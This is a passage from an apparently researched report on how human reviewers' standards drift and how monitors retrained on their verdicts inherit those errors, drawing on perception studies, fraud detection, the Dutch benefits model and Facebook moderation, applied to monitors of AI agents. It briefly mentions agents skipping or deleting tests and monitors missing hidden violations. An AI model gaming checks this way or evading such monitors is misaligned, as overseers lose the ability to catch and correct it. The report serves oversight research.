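This may not apply to most reviewers. The double jump in Mackworth's task is over in a moment, so anyone who looks away will miss it. People who screen medical images can keep looking until they choose to move on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*), and a reviewer can reread a transcript. The review task closest to Mackworth's is watching an agent's actions live, with a few seconds to stop each one.

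People's minds can wander even when the item stays on the screen. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 members of the public as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute misses of rare targets mainly to drifting attention, whereas the usual explanation is that people want more evidence.

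The cause of reviewers' misses matters for retraining, because monitors mainly learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Misses caused by lapses in attention are more or less random, so they should harm the monitor less than the same number of misses by reviewers who have come to require stronger evidence before flagging something.

### Deference and anchoring

Before reviewers read an item, they know that the monitor flagged it, and they may also see the monitor's score or explanation. People who receive a machine's verdict often defer to it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but very experienced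 radiologists still dropped from 82% to 46%.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

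*Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to everyday review work, in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a label as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong labels. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus pay had no consistent effect. The effort each choice requires may therefore matter as much as the instructions. If confirming a flag means writing a report and dismissing it takes one click, reviewers will probably dismiss more flags.

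Reviewers' judgments also depend on when they see the AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first can therefore anchor people to their own view, which helps them resist bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice.

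Deference led to more and more false positives in the hospital simulations, but it could just as easily lead to more misses if an automated investigation recommends closing a case before a person reads it, or if an auditor knows that the monitor passed a run. Reviewers who see a suspicion score could also come to treat any flag just above the threshold as weak, and retraining on their dismissals would then raise the threshold in practice. This effect of scores is an extrapolation, since the experiments tested suggested answers and not suspicion scores.

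### Widening the category

People can also become stricter when what they are looking for becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually cut that share to 6% for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' judgments stayed the same.

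The shift was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the change was sudden. In another version, they asked students to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered some a chance at a $10 bonus for being consistent. Students offered the bonus behaved more like the group with a steady supply of blue dots, but they still shifted. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue.

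The task in the last of the seven studies resembles a reviewer's work. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using scores from several hundred online raters. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, those students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

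Reviewers who shifted like this would confirm more borderline flags, and a monitor retrained on their decisions would become stricter. If a developer's agents improved, reviewers might start confirming milder cases, and the number of confirmed violations could stay level. Levari and colleagues warn that institutions working to reduce social problems may similarly fail to notice their own success. Engineers who complain that reviewers have become too picky may therefore be right, and in that case raising the threshold could restore the original standard.

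### Why rarity works in both directions

When targets became rare, the luggage searchers reported too few of them, while the ethics reviewers began to see them where they hadn't before. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that much of the difference depends on whether people are told if each answer was right.

Their first experiment used the blue and purple dots again, with 51 online participants in the main analysis. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without it. In both versions, blue dots made up half of the first 200 trials and 10% of the next 400. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were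 rounded or bumpy, gave similar results when the version without feedback came first.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people watch for different warning signs depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they can tell only how often they answer "yes". When that number falls, they may suspect that they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and start saying "yes" more readily. With feedback, they can see their mistakes. Most of these are now false alarms, because nearly everything they look at is harmless, so they become more cautious about saying "yes".

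People can also carry a standard from one setting into another. Those who did the feedback version first tended to stay cautious after the feedback stopped, and with the shapes this caution kept the category from widening at all. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) found a similar carry-over in judgments of skin lesions. A reviewer's first weeks of training could therefore influence later decisions, although these experiments tested only short sessions.

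Feedback explains only part of the shift. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis of search tasks, immediate feedback made the cautious shift larger, but removing feedback didn't generally produce the opposite shift. In two tasks they discuss, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the cautious shift disappeared without feedback, but people did not reliably become stricter.

The tasks also differ in what makes them hard. A gun in a suitcase is easy to recognise once found, but it may be hidden among other objects, and the searcher can give up too soon. A bluish-purple dot is in plain sight, so the participant only has to decide what to call it. Reviewing an AI agent involves both kinds of task, because the reviewer has to find the suspicious step in a long transcript and then decide whether it breaks the rule. The same reviewer could overlook more hidden violations and judge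 visible borderline cases more harshly. A monitor trained on those decisions would get stricter about some behaviour and laxer about the rest, though its total number of flags might barely change.

### Criteria that change during grading

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters chose the category, and people's use of it shifted. People who evaluate language models often have to work out the criteria themselves. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners do this with EvalGen, a tool that turns people's criteria into automatic checks and then compares the checks with those people's own grades.

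The practitioners changed their criteria as they graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones to fit the model's behavior. They had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading.

Some of these shifts are useful. Nobody can write a rule against a form of cheating they haven't imagined, so a reviewer who finds a new one should be able to add it. If the organisation then updates its written standard, the change is recalibration. Reinterpreting a criterion to fit the model's behaviour is more worrying. A reviewer who sees agents skip the same test fifty times may decide that the rule was never meant to cover that test. Retraining the monitor on that reviewer's later decisions would lower its recall, even though nobody agreed to change the rule.

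Early and late corrections would also follow different standards, so a training set that mixes them would give the monitor contradictory examples. The study covered only nine people using one tool, so it can't show how common this shift is or which direction it usually takes. It does show that a rubric written before anyone has read many transcripts will probably change once people read more of them.

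### Measuring drift with an unchanged item

If people's standards and the things they judge both change, a rise in ratings could come from either. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a control to separate the two effects. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, the control, was a human-written idea from a published paper and was the same both times. The participants didn't know that one idea would be repeated.

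Between the two rounds, the team adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round of human ratings, then used it to pick the AI ideas for the second round. If the adjustment worked, people should have liked the new selection better. They did, by 0.29 points on a 0-to-10 scale, which would count as an improvement in most studies.

But the control idea also rose, by 0.44 points, although not a word of it had changed. This rise can only have come from the raters. To correct for it, the team subtracted each person's change on the control from the same person's change on the AI ideas:

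estimated improvement = change in AI ideas − change in control

This averaged −0.16, so the apparent gain disappeared. Without the control, nobody could have known whether the selected ideas were better or the raters were just more generous.

However, the evidence for a general upward drift is weak. The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.121, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), and whether it reached significance depended on how the researchers handled outliers. The corrected result is just as uncertain, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the evaluator may have produced a real improvement that the study was too small to detect.

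The subtraction is also valid only if people's standards shifted equally for both kinds of idea. If people rated the control higher because they had seen it before, the correction would subtract too much from the ratings of the new AI ideas. Zhang and colleagues tried to check this with another 24 people, who rated the same seven ideas twice. Their ratings rose by only 0.13 points, which was also not significant. This is somewhat reassuring, though the group was small.

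The study is more convincing in showing that the same person often gave the same idea quite different scores. An individual's score had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the person had changed their mind. The relative importance people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. If the same holds for a monitor's reviewers, they could keep agreeing on the rubric while their threshold for confirming a flag moves up or down.

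Retraining a monitor on judgments that drift like this would move it in the same direction as the reviewers. The control item could be used to detect the drift, but this takes a lot of data. If the true shift were as large as the one Zhang and colleagues measured, a study with one control per person would need about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer with 22 reviewers would have to give each of them many repeated cases. Planted test items, which some organisations already use, could serve this purpose.

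### The dispute over decision fatigue

Many people believe that making decisions all day wears down judgment. The most famous evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), in which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges in Israeli parole hearings. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session. This fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easy default of leaving the prisoner where he is.

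Critics soon pointed out that the cases did not arrive in random order. In *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners won parole 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

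Glöckner raised a different objection in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, so if a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner used simulations to show that such planning could produce a substantial decline in favourable rulings without any fatigue, and concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect.

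The wider theory of decision fatigue has also done poorly in tests. It drew on the idea that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues tested that idea in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson and colleagues (2025) followed an analysis plan fixed in advance and found no sign of decision fatigue in the decisions of nurses on a Swedish medical helpline.

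The parole study is poor evidence that each decision makes the next one worse, although a tired reviewer at the end of a double shift may well make worse decisions. If fatigue did push reviewers towards the easiest response, its effect on the monitor would depend on which response that was. In a queue where 96% of flags are false, the easiest response would usually be to dismiss the flag.

If a team reviews its flags from the highest score to the lowest, its reviewers will dismiss more flags in the afternoon than in the morning because the afternoon's flags are weaker. An analyst who studies the review records without accounting for this order might blame fatigue and discard good corrections. Randomising the order of the queue for a few weeks would show whether fatigue or the order explains the difference.

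### Trained staff over months of work

The low-prevalence effect does not seem to go away with training. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained airport screeners looked through five sets of X-rayed bags and were better at finding weapons in the one set that contained many. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when fakes are rare.

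Feedback affects experts as well. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), experts and novices had to pick out cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, feedback made both groups more cautious when such cells were rare, and neither group shifted significantly without it. Lyu and colleagues cite a similar result for fingerprint examiners.

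There is much less evidence that professionals widen their categories. Levari and colleagues tested students, who had no written policy, no colleagues to consult and no responsibility for the outcome. An experienced reviewer with a detailed rubric and a file of past decisions may apply a category more consistently. But asking the students to be consistent didn't stop them from widening their categories, so a rubric that only tells reviewers to apply the same standard every day probably won't be enough.

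A bigger gap is that most of these experiments lasted a single session, and even the Duke researchers' ratings of their ideas were usually only about three weeks apart. Over months of work, small shifts could add up, or reviewers could settle into a stable standard after the first few weeks. Laboratory studies can't show which happens, and they also leave out quotas, staff turnover and the other working conditions that affect content moderators.

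Unlike reviewers at work, participants in laboratory experiments also get immediate feedback on every answer. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that this is impossible in real security work, because nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. A reviewer of AI agents is likely to get feedback only when someone complains. An engineer may object when a reviewer confirms a flag on harmless work, but a reviewer who dismisses a real violation may never hear about it.

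Almost all the mistakes such a reviewer learns about are therefore false alarms. If Lyu and colleagues are right about why feedback makes people cautious, this one-sided feedback should lead reviewers to dismiss more flags, and a monitor retrained on their decisions should then produce more misses. Nobody has tested that prediction on people who review AI monitors' flags, and Lyu and colleagues leave delayed and incomplete feedback to future experiments.

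## Studies of fraud detection systems that learn from investigators

A bank's fraud investigators can check an alert by phoning the cardholder. They also hear about many of the frauds their system missed, because customers complain about payments they didn't make. Researchers can use these records to measure what happens when a monitor keeps learning from the people who check it. Investigators of money laundering and benefit fraud have much less evidence of this kind, so their systems are a closer match for monitors of AI agents.

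### How card fraud systems learn

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one that a payments company used every day. Simple rules block the most obvious frauds before the payment goes through. Further rules and a trained model then score the rest, and investigators check the payments scored as riskiest. They phone the cardholder, record whether the payment was genuine, and block the card if the payment was fraudulent. At the end of each day, the company retrains the model on these verdicts. The model's scores therefore determine which payments get the verdicts that shape its later scores, a loop the paper calls the alert-feedback interaction.

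Labels for all the other payments arrive late, because customers can take days or weeks to read their statements and dispute a payment. If nobody has complained after a set time, such as a month, the company assumes that the payment was genuine. These late labels cover every payment, so they reveal many of the model's misses. However, a fraud that the system misses and the customer doesn't notice enters the training data as a genuine payment. The labels can also be out of date by the time they arrive, because fraudsters' methods and customers' habits change.

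Investigators can check very few payments, so the company cares most about the precision of its alerts. If too many alerts are false, investigators may start to ignore them.

### Why two models did better than one

Investigators' verdicts are a poor sample of all payments, a problem known as selective labels. Only about 0.2% of the payments in these studies were fraudulent, while frauds often made up more than half of the alerts. The sample also depends on the model that selected it. A model trained only on verdicts learns to tell frauds from payments that look like frauds, but may learn little about ordinary payments.

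Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, tested how to combine the two kinds of label. They replayed 21.8 million European card payments from 2013 and early 2014, and another 7.6 million from later in 2014. Each day, the model could send 100 alerts to investigators, and the late labels arrived after a week. One approach pooled all the labels and trained a single model. The other trained one model on the verdicts and a second on the late labels, then averaged their scores:

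fraud score = ½ × (verdict model's score) + ½ × (late-label model's score)

The table gives the average number of frauds per 100 alerts.

| Training labels | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54 | 55 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 56 | 56 |
| Verdicts only | 61 | 60 |
| Both, in two separate models | 70 | 66 |

Training one model on both the investigators' verdicts and the late labels worked worse than training on the verdicts alone, because the late labels far outnumbered the verdicts. A week of verdicts provided 700 labels, while 16 days of late labels provided about 2.6 million. Averaging two models, one trained on each set, gives the verdicts half the influence however few there are.

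The investigators' verdicts are valuable only partly because they are more recent. In their 2017 study, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested an ideal model that received the correct label of every payment from the past week, which no real company could have. On 54 million payments from 2014 and 2015, 63% of this model's alerts were frauds, compared with 73% for a model trained only on verdicts and 77% for the two-model system. A model seems to learn more about difficult cases from other difficult cases than from a large number of easy ones.

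However, the verdict-only model was the worst at ranking the whole stream of payments, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.96 for the ideal model and 0.94 for the two-model system. A company that judged its models only by the precision of their alerts would choose the verdict-only model over the ideal one and miss this weakness. Most developers of AI agents would also have trouble seeing it, because they have no late labels for the runs their monitor passes.

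Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried the usual correction, which gives more weight to the kinds of payment that rarely get a verdict. It reduced the verdict-only model's precision from 73% to 68% on the later data and from 73% to 59% on the 2013 data. The payments most likely to get a verdict are also the most likely to be frauds, so the correction gave the least weight to the most useful examples. The same correction worked when the researchers drew the training sample at random from payments above €500. These results fit De-Arteaga and colleagues' warning about reweighting.

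Regular retraining helped. In a version of the test with a 15-day delay, a model trained only once found 20 fraudulent cards for every 100 checked in the 2013 data. Retraining it daily on late labels raised this to 24, and the two-model system found 38. In the later data, daily retraining raised the number only from 23 to 24, but the two-model system again found 38.

These results reveal little about the effect of reviewers' mistakes, though, because the researchers replayed old payments and looked up the recorded label whenever a model raised an alert. Their simulated investigators never got tired, deferred to the model or changed their standard. The tests show that a monitor can learn well from a skewed sample of accurate verdicts, provided it also has labels for everything else.

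### Spending checks on unlikely cases

A company could have its investigators spend some of their time checking payments that don't look especially risky, so that the model also learns from payments it wouldn't normally flag. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, and each check would leave a riskier payment unchecked.

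In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested exploration on 12 million payments from Worldline, a payments company. The data covered 60 days, with about 200,000 payments and 100 checks a day. They reserved five of the daily checks for exploration and compared several ways of choosing them. None made the top 100 alerts more precise than checking the 100 riskiest payments, and choosing the five at random made the alerts significantly less precise.

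The small budget probably explains much of this. Five random checks a day for 60 days cover 300 payments, which would contain 0.6 frauds on average at a fraud rate of 0.2%. Checking payments the model was unsure about wouldn't have found many more. In the researchers' card data, only 0.35% of cards with scores near the middle of the range were fraudulent, compared with 0.13% of all cards.

Another method worked better and took no investigator time. Each day, the researchers picked 1,000 unchecked payments at random, labelled them all genuine, and added them to the training data. This raised precision by 5.84%. About two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong on an average day, but the benefit of giving the model examples of ordinary payments outweighed these errors. Precision was highest when they added about 2% of the day's payments, or roughly 4,000, and fell when they added many more.

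An AI developer could copy this method, but any missed violation among the added runs would train the next version to pass similar runs. In the running example, the original monitor misses 10 violations among about 97,900 unflagged runs, so a random daily sample of 1,000 would include a missed violation only about once every ten days. The danger is greatest for a kind of violation that the monitor never flags, because all its labels for that kind are wrong. In card fraud, a customer's complaint can supply the correct label.

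Carcillo and colleagues' results are also weaker evidence against random audits than they may appear. They measured whether exploration made the alerts more precise, but an audit can measure how many violations a monitor misses without improving the monitor. They also cite earlier work in which random sampling was better than focusing on uncertain cases at detecting changes far from the model's decision boundary. A new type of violation that looks completely harmless to the monitor would be such a change, and their 60 days of payments may have contained few such changes.

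### When investigators' decisions are the only truth

A bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering rarely finds out whether the customer was guilty. There is usually no cardholder to phone and no victim to complain. The bank can still train a model, but only to predict what investigators would report.

Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, built a model that learns from investigators, using data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The bank's rules raised alerts, and staff dismissed most of them after a simplified check. Experienced inspectors investigated the rest and decided which to report to the authorities. The training data ran from April 2014 to June 2016 and contained 603 reported transactions, 13,782 that staff or inspectors had reviewed but not reported, and 13,782 random transactions that had never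 raised an alert. The researchers tested the model on the following six months.

Banks and researchers often leave one of the last two groups out of the training data. Jullum and colleagues measured how much this weakens detection, using the same number of training examples each time. The last column shows how many test transactions staff would have to check, starting with the most suspicious, to find 95% of those the bank had reported.

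| Left out of training | AUC, all transactions | AUC, alerts only | Share to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Dismissed alerts and cases | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| Transactions with no alert | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

Leaving out the dismissed alerts made the model perform worse on every measure in the table, because it gave high scores to transactions that investigators had already cleared. Jullum and colleagues suspect that some banks don't store these dismissals, since the law only requires them to file reports. Their full model would have let DNB find 95% of the reported transactions with 36% fewer checks than its rules required.

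The last row matters more for monitors of AI agents. Leaving out transactions that had never raised an alert barely reduced the model's performance on alerts but greatly reduced its performance on all transactions. A developer that evaluates its monitor only on flagged runs could miss similar damage.

Even the test on all transactions couldn't reveal money laundering that the bank had overlooked, because nobody had investigated the transactions without alerts and the researchers counted them all as legitimate in both training and testing. Finding 95% of reported transactions therefore doesn't mean finding 95% of money laundering, and a model would have scored well for copying the inspectors' mistakes.

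The model's inputs could also reinforce old decisions, because they included 18 measures of how often the sender's and receiver's past transactions had led to alerts, cases or reports. These measures are useful if past suspicion predicts future crime, but they could also keep a wrongly suspected customer under suspicion or help a wrongly cleared customer avoid scrutiny. Jullum and colleagues didn't follow the model through repeated retraining, so they couldn't tell whether either happens. The legal cases against U.S. Bank and TD Bank concern a more deliberate problem, in which the banks restricted the monitoring itself.

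### The Dutch benefits model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare and rent benefit applications its staff should check by hand. The model became part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded money back from them. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model learned.

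Staff built the model from a set of risk indicators and examples of correct and incorrect applications. At first, most of the examples were applications that staff had checked by hand. Later, they added applications that the model had selected, so it learned partly from its own selections. When staff updated the model, the weights of the indicators changed, and indicators that no longer predicted errors dropped out.

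Every month, the model scored each application between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, and payments or increases had to wait until they finished checking, sometimes for months.

The office had two safeguards that the simulations and experiments would support. Staff also checked some applications chosen at random, so the examples didn't come only from those with high scores. The people checking applications weren't shown the risk score or told why an application had been selected, so they couldn't defer to the score.

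Neither safeguard could correct a standard that was too harsh to begin with. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), staff applied the rules strictly until the end of 2019. They could stop and reclaim a family's childcare benefit because some information was missing or the parents hadn't paid a small part of their own contribution. The 2021 letter adds that staff wrongly corrected benefits when the office itself had failed to record documents properly. Random selection would have produced a fairer sample of applications, but staff would have judged them by the same rules.

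If these decisions entered the training data as incorrect applications, the model learned to find people who had trouble with the paperwork as well as people who cheated. This is likely, because the office trained the model on its staff's decisions. But the letters don't give the number of such labels or their effect on later scores.

Staff checked about 79,000 people after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. The ministry found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented in this group. It attributes part of this to demographics, since people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but concedes that it can't rule out bias in the model. The imbalance could have come from real differences in error rates, the original choice of indicators, strict decisions or the feedback loop, and the published figures don't separate these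 possible causes.

The best evidence on the feedback loop is the history of the nationality indicator, in which new labels weakened an early suspicion rather than reinforcing it. Staff included the indicator in 2013 partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians, and partly because they had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Its influence shrank over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from these people. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

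Removing the explicit nationality indicator took more than five years, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory throughout. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) records fines totalling €2.75 million for unlawful processing by the benefits office, which had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The ministry later acknowledged that another indicator, meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands, was also linked to nationality. Removing the explicit indicator may therefore not have removed all of its effect.

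Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as an algorithm that changed itself without explicit programming. The ministry's account gives staff a larger role, since they supplied the examples and sometimes added or removed indicators. Both accounts say the model learned from experience. Amnesty International also reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

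This pressure favoured more findings, whereas the usual worry about capture is that an organisation wants fewer flags. The case isn't a clear example of drift either, because strict enforcement was official policy. It mainly shows that a monitor can accurately learn a bad standard. The office evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results along the way, but the ministry admits that it didn't think enough about the model's purpose and overall results.

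Amnesty International (2026) now argues that no risk-profiling system can be neutral, because data about people's past always reflects earlier injustices. An AI agent's runs have no such social history, but the underlying objection still applies whenever an organisation treats its own past decisions as the truth.

### What carries over to AI agents

Card fraud investigators can ask the cardholder whether a charge was genuine. Reviewers of AI agents can reread a transcript or question the engineer who started the run, but the engineer may not know what the agent did. Their verdicts therefore depend more on judgment, as a money-laundering inspector's do, and a developer can't assume that its monitor will learn as well from those verdicts as the card fraud models did from accurate labels.

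Developers sometimes learn of violations later, when a user complains, a colleague finds a deleted test, or a security team traces an incident back to an agent. They can then check whether the monitor flagged each of those runs at the time. The number it didn't flag is the minimum number of violations it missed. Developers shouldn't copy the card companies' rule that a payment is genuine if nobody complains, because they would then label well-hidden violations harmless.

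Exploration would find few of the hidden violations. In the running example, using 5% of reviews to check random unflagged runs would find one roughly every three months. These reviews would provide too few examples to retrain a monitor, but they could reveal a sudden, large increase in misses.

The advice about training data is easier to follow. A developer can store every dismissal, keep reviewers' verdicts separate from other labels, and test each new version on unflagged runs as well as flagged ones. It is uncertain how much this would help, because the card and bank studies used data that are now about ten years old or more and models made of many decision trees.

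Amnesty International's 2021 report recommends banning public bodies from using models that keep learning after deployment for decisions with serious consequences. A frozen monitor can't learn its reviewers' mistakes, but it can miss more when behaviour changes. In the 2013 card fraud data, the two-model system found nearly twice as many fraudulent cards as the frozen one. AI agents may change even faster than fraudsters, because developers keep replacing the models that run them. Instead of freezing the monitor, a developer could retrain it on a schedule and test each version on a reference set before releasing it.

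## Records of content moderation on large platforms

Social media platforms also retune their monitors on people's decisions. Labels for bullying or hate speech are judgments, like the labels in money-laundering cases, because a moderator has to decide whether each post breaks the rule. They also depend on the platform's rules, budget and procedures.

### How a decision becomes a label

A moderator's decision to remove a post or leave it up can become a training label for a classifier, a model that sorts posts by whether they break a rule. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now uses such labels to train language models. The training data included reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

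A post can reach a moderator because a classifier flagged it, a user reported it or its author appealed against its removal. User reports can reveal posts that the classifier missed, but a hateful post may go unreported if only people who agree with it see it. Appeals mostly reveal false positives, since people whose posts are removed have a reason to complain. A model that learned mainly from appeals would be trained on many posts it had wrongly removed and few it had wrongly left up. It would drift towards removing less, even if moderators decided every appeal correctly.

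The procedure for removing a post also affects the labels. In 2025, Meta began requiring several layers of review before some removals. Suppose two moderators, working independently, would each remove 90% of the violations and 10% of the harmless posts they see. Requiring both to agree lowers the share of harmless posts removed from 10% to 1%, but it raises the share of violations recorded as acceptable from 10% to 19%. A classifier trained on the outcomes will learn from those mislabeled violations. Storing each moderator's decision as well as the outcome would preserve the disagreements.

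Training moderators differently can also change their labels a lot. Meta estimates how much violating content people see by having reviewers label a sample. At the end of 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. If that is right, reviewers found about 50% more violating content in what may have been a similar mix. The new labels could well be more accurate, but they would conflict with older ones in the training data.

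Meta's public summaries don't include moderators' quotas, time per post or turnover, so outsiders can't tell how many wrong labels come from haste or fatigue. A strict quota would probably push moderators towards whichever decision takes less work, just as people in Beck and colleagues' labelling experiment accepted more wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort.

Meta publishes error rates for its removals. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the third quarter of 2025, precision, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The EU's Digital Services Act also requires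 platforms to report the possible error rate of their automated moderation. But a platform with 90% precision could still miss most of the hate speech its users post, and some Facebook employees believed that Facebook was missing most of it.

### Facebook's plans to cut the review of hate speech

In 2021, lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave US authorities internal company documents. Some described 2019 plans to cut the cost of human review of hate speech by 15% by the end of June that year. This review was then costing $2 million a week, according to Wall Street Journal figures in ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*. Hindutva Watch's *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team*, a repost of an Indian Express article, quotes a strategy note in which staff described working to take many more actions with the same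 capacity.

The documents contain several ideas for saving money. The August 2019 strategy note suggested reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts that Facebook's own systems had detected, and fewer appeals (Newslaundry, 2021). Another document suggested ignoring complaints that seemed "benign" and making it harder to appeal, according to the Daily Dot. Platformer's *The tier list* describes a May 2019 note that announced new hurdles for users who wanted to report hate speech.

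Each of these savings also deprives the classifier of some labels. The company discovers fewer of the classifier's misses when users file fewer reports, and fewer of its false positives when they file fewer appeals. The Journal reported, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, that Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made the company more dependent on AI and made the AI look more successful than it was.

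That second effect came from the statistic Facebook liked to publicise, its proactive rate:

proactive rate = removals that Facebook's systems found first / all removals

For hate speech, the rate rose from 38% in 2018 to 96.7% in the first three months of 2021, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited a similar figure to Congress. But the internal documents suggested that the company removed 5% or less of the hate speech on Facebook, according to the Daily Maverick. One employee thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10% to 20% without a major change in strategy.

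A platform can have a high proactive rate while removing little of its hate speech. Suppose people write 1,000 hateful posts on Facebook. The company's systems find and remove 29 of them, and reviewers remove another 21 after users complain. The company has removed 5% of the hate speech, and its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that its systems found, is 58%. Then it makes complaining harder and gives reviewers less time for complaints, so they remove only one reported post. The systems still remove 29 posts, but the proactive rate rises to 97% and the share of hate speech removed falls to 3%.

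Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, responded within hours of the Journal's article in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). Rosen agreed that the proactive rate doesn't measure what the company misses, and preferred prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of violating content. The prevalence of hate speech was about 0.05%, having fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. Rosen added that Facebook also shows probable hate speech to fewer people without removing it, and that a high threshold for automatic removal protects people who describe or condemn the abuse they have received.

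Prevalence is the better measure because it counts the posts the company failed to remove, but it doesn't refute the employees' estimate. Hate speech can be a tiny share of what people see even on a platform that removes almost none of it. The fall in prevalence is more relevant, but the company could have caused it by removing more hateful posts or by showing them to fewer people.

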